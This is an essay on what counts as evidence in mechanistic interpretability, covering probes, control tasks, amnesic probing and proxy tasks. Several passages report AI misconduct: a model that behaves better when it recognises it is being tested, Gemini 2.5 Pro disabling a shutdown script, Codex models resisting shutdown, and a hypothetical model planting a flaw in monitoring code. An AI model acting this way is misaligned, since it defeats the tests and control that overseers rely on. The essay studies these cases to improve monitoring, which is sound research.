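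The categories also overlap more than either side tends to assume. Ross (2020), in *Distinguishing topological and causal explanation*, argues that some explanations use both topological and causal information. Brun, in *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?*, compares several accounts of computational explanation, including Chirimuuta's and Ross's, and concludes that many of them, but not all, can meet the same criteria as causal explanations.

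Hochstein's own reply is more useful. He grants that an efficient coding explanation needn't mention the mechanism, but argues that we need to know about the mechanism to tell when the explanation applies. A computation that uses few resources in one circuit may use many in another, so we can't call it efficient for a particular brain without knowing something about how that brain works. Similarly, the bottleneck explanation fails if a connection bypasses the binary unit, so somebody has to check that none does. This is a good reason to study mechanisms, but it doesn't refute Chirimuuta's point, because what we need to know to justify an explanation doesn't have to be part of it.

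A circuit's efficiency also doesn't fully explain why it exists. Some process, such as evolution or learning, must have favoured it.

### Explaining a network by its training

We know what code produces an artificial network. In 2019, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They concluded that such a network is far easier to understand through that code than through its connections or the responses of its neurons.

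Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, want to build a theory on this basis. They describe a learning system by four components: the architecture, the data, the task (a measure of performance, L) and the learning rule. A typical rule is:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) is the list of all weights after t steps. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which L rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers L. The learning rate η sets the step size. The aim is to develop a "learning mechanics" that uses these components to predict broad statistics of training and of the finished network.

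A network with two weights shows what such an explanation can add. Let the output be w1·x + w2·x, and let training teach the network to copy its input. With x = 1, the loss is:

L = ½(1 − w1 − w2)²

The gradient is the same for both weights, so every step adds η(1 − w1 − w2) to each. If both start at 0, they finish at 0.5. If w1 starts at 0.6 and w2 at 0, the remaining 0.4 is split equally between them, and they finish at 0.8 and 0.2.

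A researcher who inspects the second network after training can describe its whole mechanism, in which one path contributes 0.8 of the input and the other 0.2. This explains how the network copies its input, but not why one path contributes four times as much as the other. The paths differ because their starting weights differed and the training rule never changes the difference between them. The stronger path has no special role, though a researcher who saw only the finished network might look for one.

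Explanations of this kind are already useful for some large networks. When engineers make a network wider, with more neurons in each layer, the best learning rate normally falls. Theorists worked out how to rescale the network's settings so that the best rate stays almost the same. This lets engineers tune a small model and use the result for a large one, without anyone having to know what any individual neuron does.

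Simon and colleagues also describe results that would be hard to explain from the parts of any one network. Diffusion models generate images from random noise, and two with different architectures can turn the same noise into almost identical images. It makes sense to look for the cause of this match in what the two models share, such as their training data. Simon and colleagues are more careful about the wider claim that networks come to represent the world in similar ways. The apparent similarity depends on how it is measured, and nobody knows how widely the pattern holds.

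These explanations are also causal, because changing the data or the starting weights produces a different network. So, like efficient coding, they don't support the view that correlation is enough.

They also have limits as explanations. Millière and Buckner warned that knowing a model's architecture and training objective isn't the same as understanding the trained model. For the two-weight network, a few lines of algebra are enough to get from the training setup to the trained network, but nobody can do this for a large language model. Simon and colleagues say that nothing about training is hidden and that the difficulty is its complexity. Most of the models that theorists can solve are much simpler. Performance improves with scale in a regular way, but no theory can reliably predict the rate of improvement from first principles in realistic settings.

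We also can't answer every question about a particular network from its recipe. The same architecture, data, task and learning rule produced both the 0.5/0.5 split and the 0.8/0.2 split. To know which split a network has, we have to look at its starting weights or at the network itself.

Simon and colleagues also accept that their theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They compare it to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They hope to use the theory to test assumptions that interpretability researchers now take for granted, such as that features correspond to directions, or that a circuit occupies only some of a network's components. On this view, a theory of learning supplements the study of mechanisms and may explain why particular mechanisms form.

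### Describing before theorising

The comparison with biology also suggests a defence of work that doesn't yet explain anything. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn argue that interpretability researchers are still working out their goals, and so need room to explore without benchmarks (standard tests for comparing methods), fixed metrics or settled conventions about what counts as a result. They worry that benchmarks would encourage small improvements to existing ideas when the field may need different ones.

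Describing a phenomenon before explaining it has good precedents. Kepler described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them. In interpretability, the discovery of induction heads, components that let a model continue a repeated sequence, prompted theorists to study how they form. Simon and colleagues expect more cases like this, and say that interpretability gives theorists concrete phenomena to explain.

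Kepler's laws could also have been proved wrong, since anyone could check them against the sky. Descriptions of features are often harder to prove wrong. If a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder, finds none of the expected features, changes the settings and tries again, the final list of features partly reflects those expectations, even though the training uses no labels.

Critics of the field's informality, including some of the people behind the AxBench benchmark, think new ideas have a harder time succeeding without benchmarks. Researchers are likely to consider an outsider's strange idea if it scores well, but without scores, their attention goes to groups and methods that are already popular.

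The critics point to the history of sparse autoencoders. In May 2024, Anthropic amplified a feature connected with the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, which then brought up the bridge in every answer. Many researchers quickly took up the method, although nobody had shown that it steered a model better than asking the model to talk about the bridge. When AxBench made this comparison, prompting did better. A later paper, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines*, disputes this result. By then, many researchers had abandoned the method. The critics say this was mainly because influential insiders had lost faith in it.

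The critics make a good case about how the field chose its methods, but a weaker one against description in general. AxBench also tests how well a method detects a given concept in a text, and sparse autoencoders compared badly with other methods on that too. Still, a poor result for one way of finding features doesn't show that describing features is a waste of time. A benchmark doesn't have to stop anyone exploring, either. The AxBench team built theirs in a few months on a small budget, so the field could replace its tests as its questions changed.

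An exploratory phase can also last a long time. In 1995, Noam Chomsky presented his Minimalist Program in linguistics as a programme rather than a theory, and linguists still joke that it hasn't become a theory.

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues proposed studying networks from the top down, taking patterns across many neurons as the basic unit instead of single neurons and their connections. They gave a model contrasting prompts, such as instructions to be honest and to be dishonest, and looked for a direction in the activations that separated the two cases. They could then monitor that direction or push the activations along it. Monitoring the direction is correlational and pushing along it is an intervention, but neither requires knowing how the network computes it.

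### What a catalogue of features could miss

Describing first makes sense only if a later theory will need the things described. This is uncertain for features. There is good evidence that networks represent many things as directions. The strong feature hypothesis is the much stronger claim that a network represents *everything* it uses this way, and that people can understand the meaning of each direction on its own. If it were true, a long enough list of labelled features would describe the whole computation. Some researchers have hoped to make a model safe by listing its features and checking each one, but this would work only if something close to the strong hypothesis were true.

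A computer program can show why the hypothesis may be false. Many programs use a counter to keep track of how often they have repeated a step. The counter is essential, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the input or the output. If a network contained a similar component, an automatic labeller might find no pattern, or a misleading one, in the texts that activated that component. To understand the counter, one has to know what the program does with it.

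The same can be true of features that have a sensible label. In small language models, some features help track whether a noun is singular or plural so that the verb can agree with it. The texts that activate these features most strongly often suggest a narrower topic. A label based on those texts would describe them accurately but miss the feature's role in the grammatical circuit.

A longer list of features may not explain more. A network might represent the colour of a shape (red, blue or green) separately from its form (circle, triangle or square), and six features would describe this. A larger dictionary might instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle" and "blue square". Every label would be correct, and each might predict its feature's activity perfectly, but the list would not show that the network treats colour and form separately. In the extreme case, a dictionary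 with one entry for every example in the data would explain nothing.

Some knowledge may not take the form of a feature. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representations, such as a written rule, from tacit ones, which are only a system's disposition to behave in a certain way. AlphaZero, a chess program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it prefers one move to another because the search found better positions further on, its choice is easy to find, but the reason is spread over the whole search and may not be stored anywhere in the program.

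AlphaZero shows that a system can act on a reason that none of its parts represents. Its search runs outside its neural network, so the example doesn't show that language models contain anything similar. Finding an explicit representation of deception in a model would be important evidence, but failing to find one, even in a very large catalogue, wouldn't show that the model never deceives.

Interventions don't remove this difficulty, because a researcher could establish the effect of every feature on the list and still miss a computation that none of them represents.

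### Summarising, predicting, suggesting and explaining

Much of the disagreement about description comes from conflating several things a description can do. The label "citations" *summarises* the GPT-2 neuron's activity if that one word fits a long record of its activations. It *predicts* the neuron's activity if it also fits its activations on texts that nobody used to choose the label, and the usual scoring procedures test this.

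Researchers can also use the label to *form a hypothesis*, for example that GPT-2 uses the neuron to determine when to write a page number. The label doesn't have to be very accurate for this, because they test the hypothesis afterwards. Olah and Jermyn think much of the value of qualitative work comes from suggesting hypotheses.

To explain something, a description has to answer a question about why it happened. Hochstein discusses an old example in which a man is said to have fallen asleep because he took opium, and opium makes people sleep. Hochstein counts this as a causal explanation, though not a very informative one, whereas philosophers often dismiss it as a mere redescription. Hochstein is right that it tells us something, because it attributes the man's sleep to the opium and not to the late hour.

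The label can explain something in the same limited way. If deleting the citation from a text stops the neuron from activating, then the citation explains why the neuron was active. This explanation rests on more than a correlation, because deleting the citation is an experiment, even though it changes only the text and not the network. But it explains only the neuron's activity. The label doesn't explain why GPT-2 went on to write "p. 47" unless there is evidence that the output depended on the neuron.

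## The view that the standard depends on the claim and its purpose

Claims about when GPT-2's "citations" neuron is active need less evidence than claims about what it made GPT-2 write. Some researchers conclude from cases like this that no single standard fits every interpretability finding. Some of them say the evidence has to match the claim, and others judge a finding by whether it helps with a task that matters.

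### Matching the evidence to the claim

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to begin by naming what statisticians call the estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could calculate it exactly. It might be how well some activations predict a property, or how much the output changes when researchers edit those activations. A question like "Is this the honesty feature?" leaves the estimand unspecified, so two researchers can measure different things and both believe they have answered it.

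The researchers then have to check identifiability, or whether their evidence rules out other answers. If it doesn't, they are left with an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. What they can identify depends on the tests they can carry out. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look, weigh and feel the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

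The main example is refusal. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. Let h be the activations of one layer, and let y be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies. We can ask a different question about refusal at each of Pearl's three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual.

| Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
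|---|---|---|
| Do the activations vary with refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Does setting the activations to chosen values change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
| On one prompt that jailbroke the model, what change would have produced a refusal? | This change would have produced a refusal on this prompt | The same change would work on other prompts |

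We answer the question about association by comparing P(y | h) with P(y). Even if the correlation is perfect, an earlier layer may encode some other concept, such as violent wording, that affects h and refusal by separate routes. In an experiment, the researcher sets h to chosen values h̃ and compares P(y | do(h = h̃)) with P(y). This rules out the common cause because the earlier layer no longer sets h.

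The counterfactual question is at the highest of Pearl's levels, but its answer covers only one prompt. Moving up the levels therefore doesn't make a finding more general. Whether a result carries over to other prompts is a separate question at every level.

Even an experiment of the right kind can leave several interpretations open. Suppose that adding a direction v to the activations makes a model refuse more often. This shows that v can be used to control refusal, but not that the model itself has a refusal variable, because v may mix several concepts or work by a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. For the stronger claim, Joshi and colleagues want evidence that v works in different conditions and has specific effects, and ideally a causal abstraction that includes v.

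### How much ambiguity a task allows

Joshi and colleagues don't ask for a unique answer in every case, because some tasks can tolerate more ambiguity than others. A small example shows why. Suppose that a network's activations contain two quantities, s for how positive a text is and f for how formal it is, and that an interpretability method recovers these two instead:

u = s + f

v = s − f

No information is missing, since s = (u + v)/2. Someone who only wants to sort positive texts from negative ones can do it as well with u and v as with s. But someone who tries to make a text more positive by raising u by 1 and leaving v alone raises both s and f by ½, so the text also becomes more formal.

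Classification needs the least, and editing a single piece of a model's knowledge needs the most, because the editor has to change one element without disturbing the others. Joshi and colleagues put steering in between, since it may be enough to find the group of dimensions that belongs to a concept without separating the dimensions within it. They present this ranking as a starting point and leave open the minimum needed for reliable steering or editing in practice.

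### An audit of fifty papers

To see how well the wording of interpretability papers matches their methods, Joshi and colleagues carried out a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 papers. Each claim received two scores from 1 to 3. One score was for what the method can establish, so probing scored 1, deleting or replacing activations scored 2, and tests of necessity or uniqueness scored 3. The other was for what the wording asserts. "Correlates with" and "predicts" scored 1, "mediates" and "causally affects" scored 2, and "encodes", "represents", "computes" and "*the* circuit" scored 3. Then:

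gap = max(0, wording score − method score)

A probing result reported as "the model encodes X" has a gap of 2.

One claim had no valid method score. Of the other 185, 99 (53.5%) had a gap. The gap was one level in 76 of these and two levels in 23. The one-level gaps typically arose because a paper described an intervention in level-3 language. The average rate of gaps was 64% for papers on finding circuits and 35% for applied papers. Gaps were no worse in abstracts than elsewhere, so lack of space probably doesn't explain them.

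Joshi and colleagues warn that the figure measures how a reader might take the wording, not how many findings are wrong. For example, several other groups had replicated one paper's findings about a network's algorithm, though the paper had gaps.

Coding claims by their verbs is the weakest part of the audit. Researchers often write "encodes" when they mean only "can be read from", and "the circuit" when they mean "the circuit we found". Dropping the 12 gaps that depend entirely on such conventions lowers the share to 47.0%. The audit also ignored hedges, so "may encode" received the same score as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, although the audit scored it 3. Under the checklist's classification, a probing paper that used "encodes" would have no gap.

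Language models also did most of the coding. Claude Opus 4.5 coded the claims first, with human oversight, and seven models, including Opus 4.5 again, then coded them independently. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% across the models. Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 42% when it worked from a fixed prompt. All seven models gave the same wording score to just 34% of the claims, and a statistical measure of their agreement on wording was 0.56, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance.

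The audit gives good reason to think that the wording of many papers allows a stronger reading than their methods support. It can't establish how common this is in the field, because the result varies so much with the coder and the coding rules.

The top score also covers claims that have little in common. "This head computes X" is about what a component does, and "this is *the* circuit" is about whether other circuits exist. A researcher would need different experiments to test each claim.

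### From information to organisation

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate these claims more finely. They draw on neuroscience, where researchers met many of the same problems earlier, and propose five principles. All five rest on a warning that results depend on how one measures. For example, an experiment that replaces activations can give different results if the researcher corrupts the input differently or scores the output by another measure.

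The unit of explanation should be treated as a hypothesis, because researchers tend to assume that a behaviour is organised at whatever level their method happened to give a result. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers excluded the neurons that responded selectively to a task and could still read information about the task from the remaining neurons as a population. Anyone who studied only the selective neurons would have missed this. In some artificial networks, however, individual units have both a clear meaning and a clear effect. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking the neighbouring levels, though not every possible one.

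A system can contain information that it does not use, and this is true of brains as well as networks. Researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how people categorise the object.

Showing that a component affects a behavior doesn't establish that it has a particular role in that behavior. When researchers temporarily silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. The immediate breakdown is poor evidence about what the region does, because silencing it also disturbs circuits downstream. Language models can also partly compensate for a deleted component, by an amount that varies with the input.

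To find a component's role, a researcher has to say what operation it performs and derive predictions that rival accounts don't share. Suppose deleting a direction stops a chatbot from refusing requests. The direction might carry the judgement that a request is harmful, or it might start the wording of a refusal after another component has made that judgement. Both accounts predict that the refusals will stop, but if the direction carries the judgement, we would also expect the chatbot to stop calling the request harmful when asked.

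How components are organised is a separate question from what each one does. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neurons in a motor area on both sides of its brain stay active. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover by the end of the wait. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan and that the connection between them lets one restore the other. Finding only that each side carries information about the plan could not have shown this.

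Researchers can look for what stays the same and then reconsider which unit to describe. In some language models, the algorithm for a task remained fairly stable during training while the components that carried it out changed. A description of the algorithm would have lasted longer than a description of those components, which would soon have been out of date.

Under these principles, a correlational finding is a legitimate answer to a question about what information is present. It is a mistake only when offered as an answer to a question about use, role or organisation. Hu and colleagues don't expect every study to cover all these questions, or to take them in a fixed order. But they still aim to find mechanisms, and they give little guidance on how much someone with a practical problem needs to establish.

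### Success on a task that matters

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, describes an approach that starts from a practical problem. The team had once hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely, but was disappointed by its own progress and everyone else's. It now picks a goal that would help make artificial general intelligence safe, which it calls a North Star, and measures progress on a proxy task that researchers can try on today's models. A proxy task is good if success on it should make researchers more confident that they are moving towards the goal.

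The Google DeepMind team's leading example is an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing misalignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers derived a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, which raised the rate to about 8%. The Google DeepMind team thinks this was enough to repair a broken test, even though Anthropic's researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

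How much we can learn from the 8% depends on what the subtraction did. The team notes in a footnote that the direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused misbehaviour that the model would never have shown by itself. The team doubts that this happened but calls it an important possibility to check. Checking it means finding out more about the direction's role, which is the kind of question Hu and colleagues want researchers to ask. The team didn't need a full mechanism for its practical purpose, but it still needed evidence that fits the claim.

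The team's main argument for proxy tasks comes from its own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 it tried to reduce the autoencoders' error in reconstructing activations, but found it hard to say what a smaller error meant. It learned more by testing the autoencoders on tasks. The team had predicted that a probe using a few interpretable features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were useful, however, for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows any facts about a particular person or place.

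A proxy task can also test understanding. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Even using a hypothesis to predict what an intervention will do, and then trying the intervention, counts as a task. So the pragmatists accept mechanisms but object to making them a condition of useful work.

They also think that some explanations don't require looking inside the network. In one study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a series of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and added a sentence to the prompt saying that the shutdown instruction did. After that, the model always complied.

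This experiment changed only the input, as deleting a citation from a text does, so the explanation leaves out how the network got from the prompt to the decision. The explanation also may not apply to other models, since some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

One critic, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, objects that Newton and Darwin could never have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks that too many already do. This disagreement is about which research to do, and it doesn't affect what evidence a claim needs.

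### A probe used only as an alarm

A probe used as an alarm is the best case for a finding that needs no mechanism. In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team discusses monitors, classifiers that check a model's behaviour while it is running. Monitors run so often that they have to use little compute. Probes need extremely little, because the model has already computed the activations they read. The team suggests using them as a first layer of defence, backed by checks that use more compute.

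As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 conversations in every million are harmful, and that a probe flags 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. It will flag 95 of the 100 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, but the expensive check now has to cover only about 10,000 conversations instead of the full million. The developers need to know both rates, and need them to hold in use, but they don't need to know whether the model uses the information that the probe reads.

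In the small network whose output does not depend on h2, for example, a probe on h2 would still detect an input of 1 with perfect accuracy.

Joshi and colleagues can accept this, because "the probe detects harmful conversations" is a claim of association. Their audit cites a paper by János Kramár and colleagues on production probes for Gemini as an example of careful wording. The paper reports where the probes work and fail, without saying that the model "represents" anything.

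An accurate probe can flag a model's behaviour without showing what caused it. Suppose a model puts a security flaw into monitoring code, and a probe flags the code. Google DeepMind's team wants to know whether the model was scheming or merely confused, because the two would call for very different responses. The probe's accuracy can't settle that question. The team wants only enough evidence to explain this one incident, not proof that the model is safe in general.

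### When conditions change

Joshi and colleagues reply to the pragmatists that success on a proxy task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. Suppose that every harmful conversation in a probe's training data happens to be rude. A probe that detects rudeness will then score as well on that data as one that detects harm, but it will miss harmful requests that are polite.

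They point to real failures of this kind. Edits to a model's knowledge have stopped working when someone paraphrased the question, and probes have failed on data unlike their training data. They argue that by thinking about identifiability, we can work out which assumption to check before we rely on a method. In the example, we would check whether the data include polite harmful requests and rude harmless ones.

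A pragmatist can answer that we should simply test the probe on polite harmful requests. Google DeepMind's team tells researchers to keep asking how a proxy could fail to track the goal, and what happens on a different distribution of data. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss strategic deception.

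Both sides cite the disappointing results for probes built on sparse autoencoders. The pragmatists think these results show the value of testing. Joshi and colleagues say that the training data hadn't determined which features would generalise, and that identifiability makes such failures predictable. But in this case the diagnosis came after the tests. Joshi and colleagues concede that extensive robustness testing goes part of the way to making methods reliable in use, and that their framework still has to be tested on failures that haven't happened yet.

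The pragmatist's answer is convincing for an alarm against misuse, because developers can collect new conversations and retest the probe whenever conditions change. They would have to keep retesting, because further training could alter the earlier layers that feed h2 and stop the alarm from working without changing the network's output. The alarm can work even if developers don't know whether the model uses the information the probe reads, but knowing that it does might help them judge how long the alarm will last.

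The answer is weaker for an alarm against deception by future models. Google DeepMind's team admits that researchers can rarely study their real goal directly, because future models will differ from today's in many ways. In the companion post, the team also reports significant conceptual problems with simple ways of detecting deception. To test such an alarm, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive, and a model that recognises tests may not provide any.

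The approach of Joshi and colleagues also faces this difficulty, because a guarantee of identifiability holds only if its assumptions do, and somebody would have to check those assumptions for the future model too. Where today's proxy tasks are extremely limited, Google DeepMind's team usually recommends waiting until more capable models make better tasks possible.

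## Whether information that can be read from a network is used by it

Information that the model never uses can be enough for an alarm, but it can't explain the model's behaviour. Several experiments test whether networks use the information that can be read from them. The early ones, from 2018 to 2020, examined single units in image networks and probes for grammar. Many newer ones examine sparse autoencoders, and they have run into some of the same problems.

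### What a probe learns by itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the activations contain. For example, a probe could identify each word from its activations and memorise that word's usual part of speech. It would then score well even if the activations encoded only the word's identity.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They probed the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, for 45 parts of speech, using about 40,000 training sentences. Then they made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeping it fixed, so that "cat" might count as a preposition wherever it occurred. Nothing about English helps with these labels, and a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt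 and Liang define:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, didn't reliably help.

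The control also reversed the ranking of two ELMo layers. With a linear probe, the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes identify the word more easily in the first layer, which would account for its small advantage in accuracy.

Other researchers soon questioned selectivity as a measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that probes a model through prompts. The method scored 74.48% on a control task with random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. This small gap made it the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels leave the probe with nothing to read. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020)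 instead scores probes by how much information it takes to specify the labels given the activations, and reports that this removes the need to tune a probe for selectivity.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to newer questions. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), real probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) score at least 99.97%, while control probes trained on shuffled labels stay within 0.2 points of 50%. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the step. To control for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same step. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls, by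 an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A good control can show that the information is in the activations and not just in the probe, but it can't show that the network uses the information. In the small network with the unused unit h2, a probe would be just as selective on h2 as on h1.

### Properties that the task does not need

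Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network encodes information that doesn't help with the task it is trained on. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help to tell the three answers apart. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on an equally large sample of the ordinary data. They then probed both sets of networks for the tense of new sentences.

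The results were almost identical. For one architecture, the probe recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy from the network trained only on past-tense sentences and 82.9% from the comparison network, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was also nearly identical for whether the subject and object were singular or plural. The probes could not have relied on memorised words, because the words that mattered for each property differed between the training and test data.

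Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which another system had already learned from a large body of text. When the researchers started from random embeddings instead, the same probe reached only 63.1% and 63.8% for tense with the two training sets. These results are nearly the same, so even this smaller amount of information didn't depend on whether tense varied during training.

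The filter that selected past-tense sentences agreed with an existing set of tense labels only 89% of the time, so the selection probably included some present-tense sentences. A second experiment avoids this problem by using artificial strings of letters. The network's task was to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted the letter c at random into half the strings, so its presence was unrelated to the answer. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. It did worse on networks with smaller internal representations, which suggests that spare capacity makes it easier for a network to retain irrelevant information.

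Ravichander and colleagues call this incidental encoding. Because it can happen, a successful probe doesn't show that the training task required the property, let alone that training put it there for a purpose. The networks they tested predate today's large language models and don't include transformers, the architecture behind those models. But one clear case is enough to refute the inference that a network needs whatever a probe can read from it.

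### Removing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) intervened on BERT, a transformer that predicts words from their context, to test which readable properties it uses. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, deleted the directions the probe used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until a linear probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer.

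Deleting anything from the activations might do damage, so as a control they deleted the same number of random directions. Without any deletion, BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
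| Part of speech, fine-grained | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, such as a person or place | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes predicted phrase boundaries far more accurately than chance, but removing the boundary information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Removing the directions that carried part-of-speech information damaged its predictions much more than removing random directions, so the predictions depended on something in those directions.

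The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret. The procedure deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and deleting 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered to above 92% for every other property but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the deletion had evidently removed unrelated information too.

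Elazar and colleagues' best-known conclusion is that probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with how much a property mattered. The phrase boundaries support the weaker claim that a property can be readable without being needed. The correlation is weak evidence because it rests on only six properties. With so few, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to pass the usual significance test. The result also depends on how we score the probes. The probe for types of name ranks first on accuracy, but most words aren't names, so always guessing "not a name" would score 86%. If we rank the probes by how far they beat always guessing the most common label, the correlation with the loss of word accuracy rises to 0.77. Six properties are too few to establish this correlation either, but it does not support the idea that readability and use are unrelated.

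The phrase-boundary result also has a limited scope, because BERT was trained to fill in hidden words, but in this test the word it had to predict was visible. When the researchers hid the word, accuracy started at 57.7%, and deleting information about the starts and ends of phrases lowered it by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. So BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly when it needs the context. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may process them in earlier layers, in which case the last layer would hold information that the model had already used.

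*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two alternative ways to delete a property. More precise deletion would matter most for grammatical relations, where the original method removed nearly everything.

### Selective units and important units

Research on image networks produced a similar dispute over single units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit favours one class of image:

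class selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 9 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. Morcos and colleagues then set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the network's errors increased.

Selective units were no more important than the rest. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095. In networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Selective units were also no more important in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs.

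Deleting one unit at a time is a weak test if several units do the same job. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that selectivity appeared to help in experiments that deleted many units together, and that another study found units selective for the angle of a line to be more important than others. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) adds that the rest of the network had adapted during training to the presence of the deleted unit. As an alternative, both papers describe discouraging selectivity during training and measuring how well the network then performs. The timing of this intervention also matters, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selective units are important in the early stages of learning.

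Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) reached a more encouraging result with a different design in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as ski resorts and kitchens, and that had received no labels for the objects in those scenes. For each unit, they compared the region of the image where it was most active with the regions showing each of 1,825 visual concepts, and labeled the unit with the concept that overlapped most. They measured overlap as the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. One unit got the label "airplane" with an overlap of only 9%, but its activity could separate airplanes from other objects in a different collection of photographs with 85.6% accuracy.

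They then deleted units and tested each kind of scene separately. The four units whose deletion most reduced accuracy on ski resorts had the labels snow, mountains, houses and trees. Deleting all four lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Deleting the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene barely changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%.

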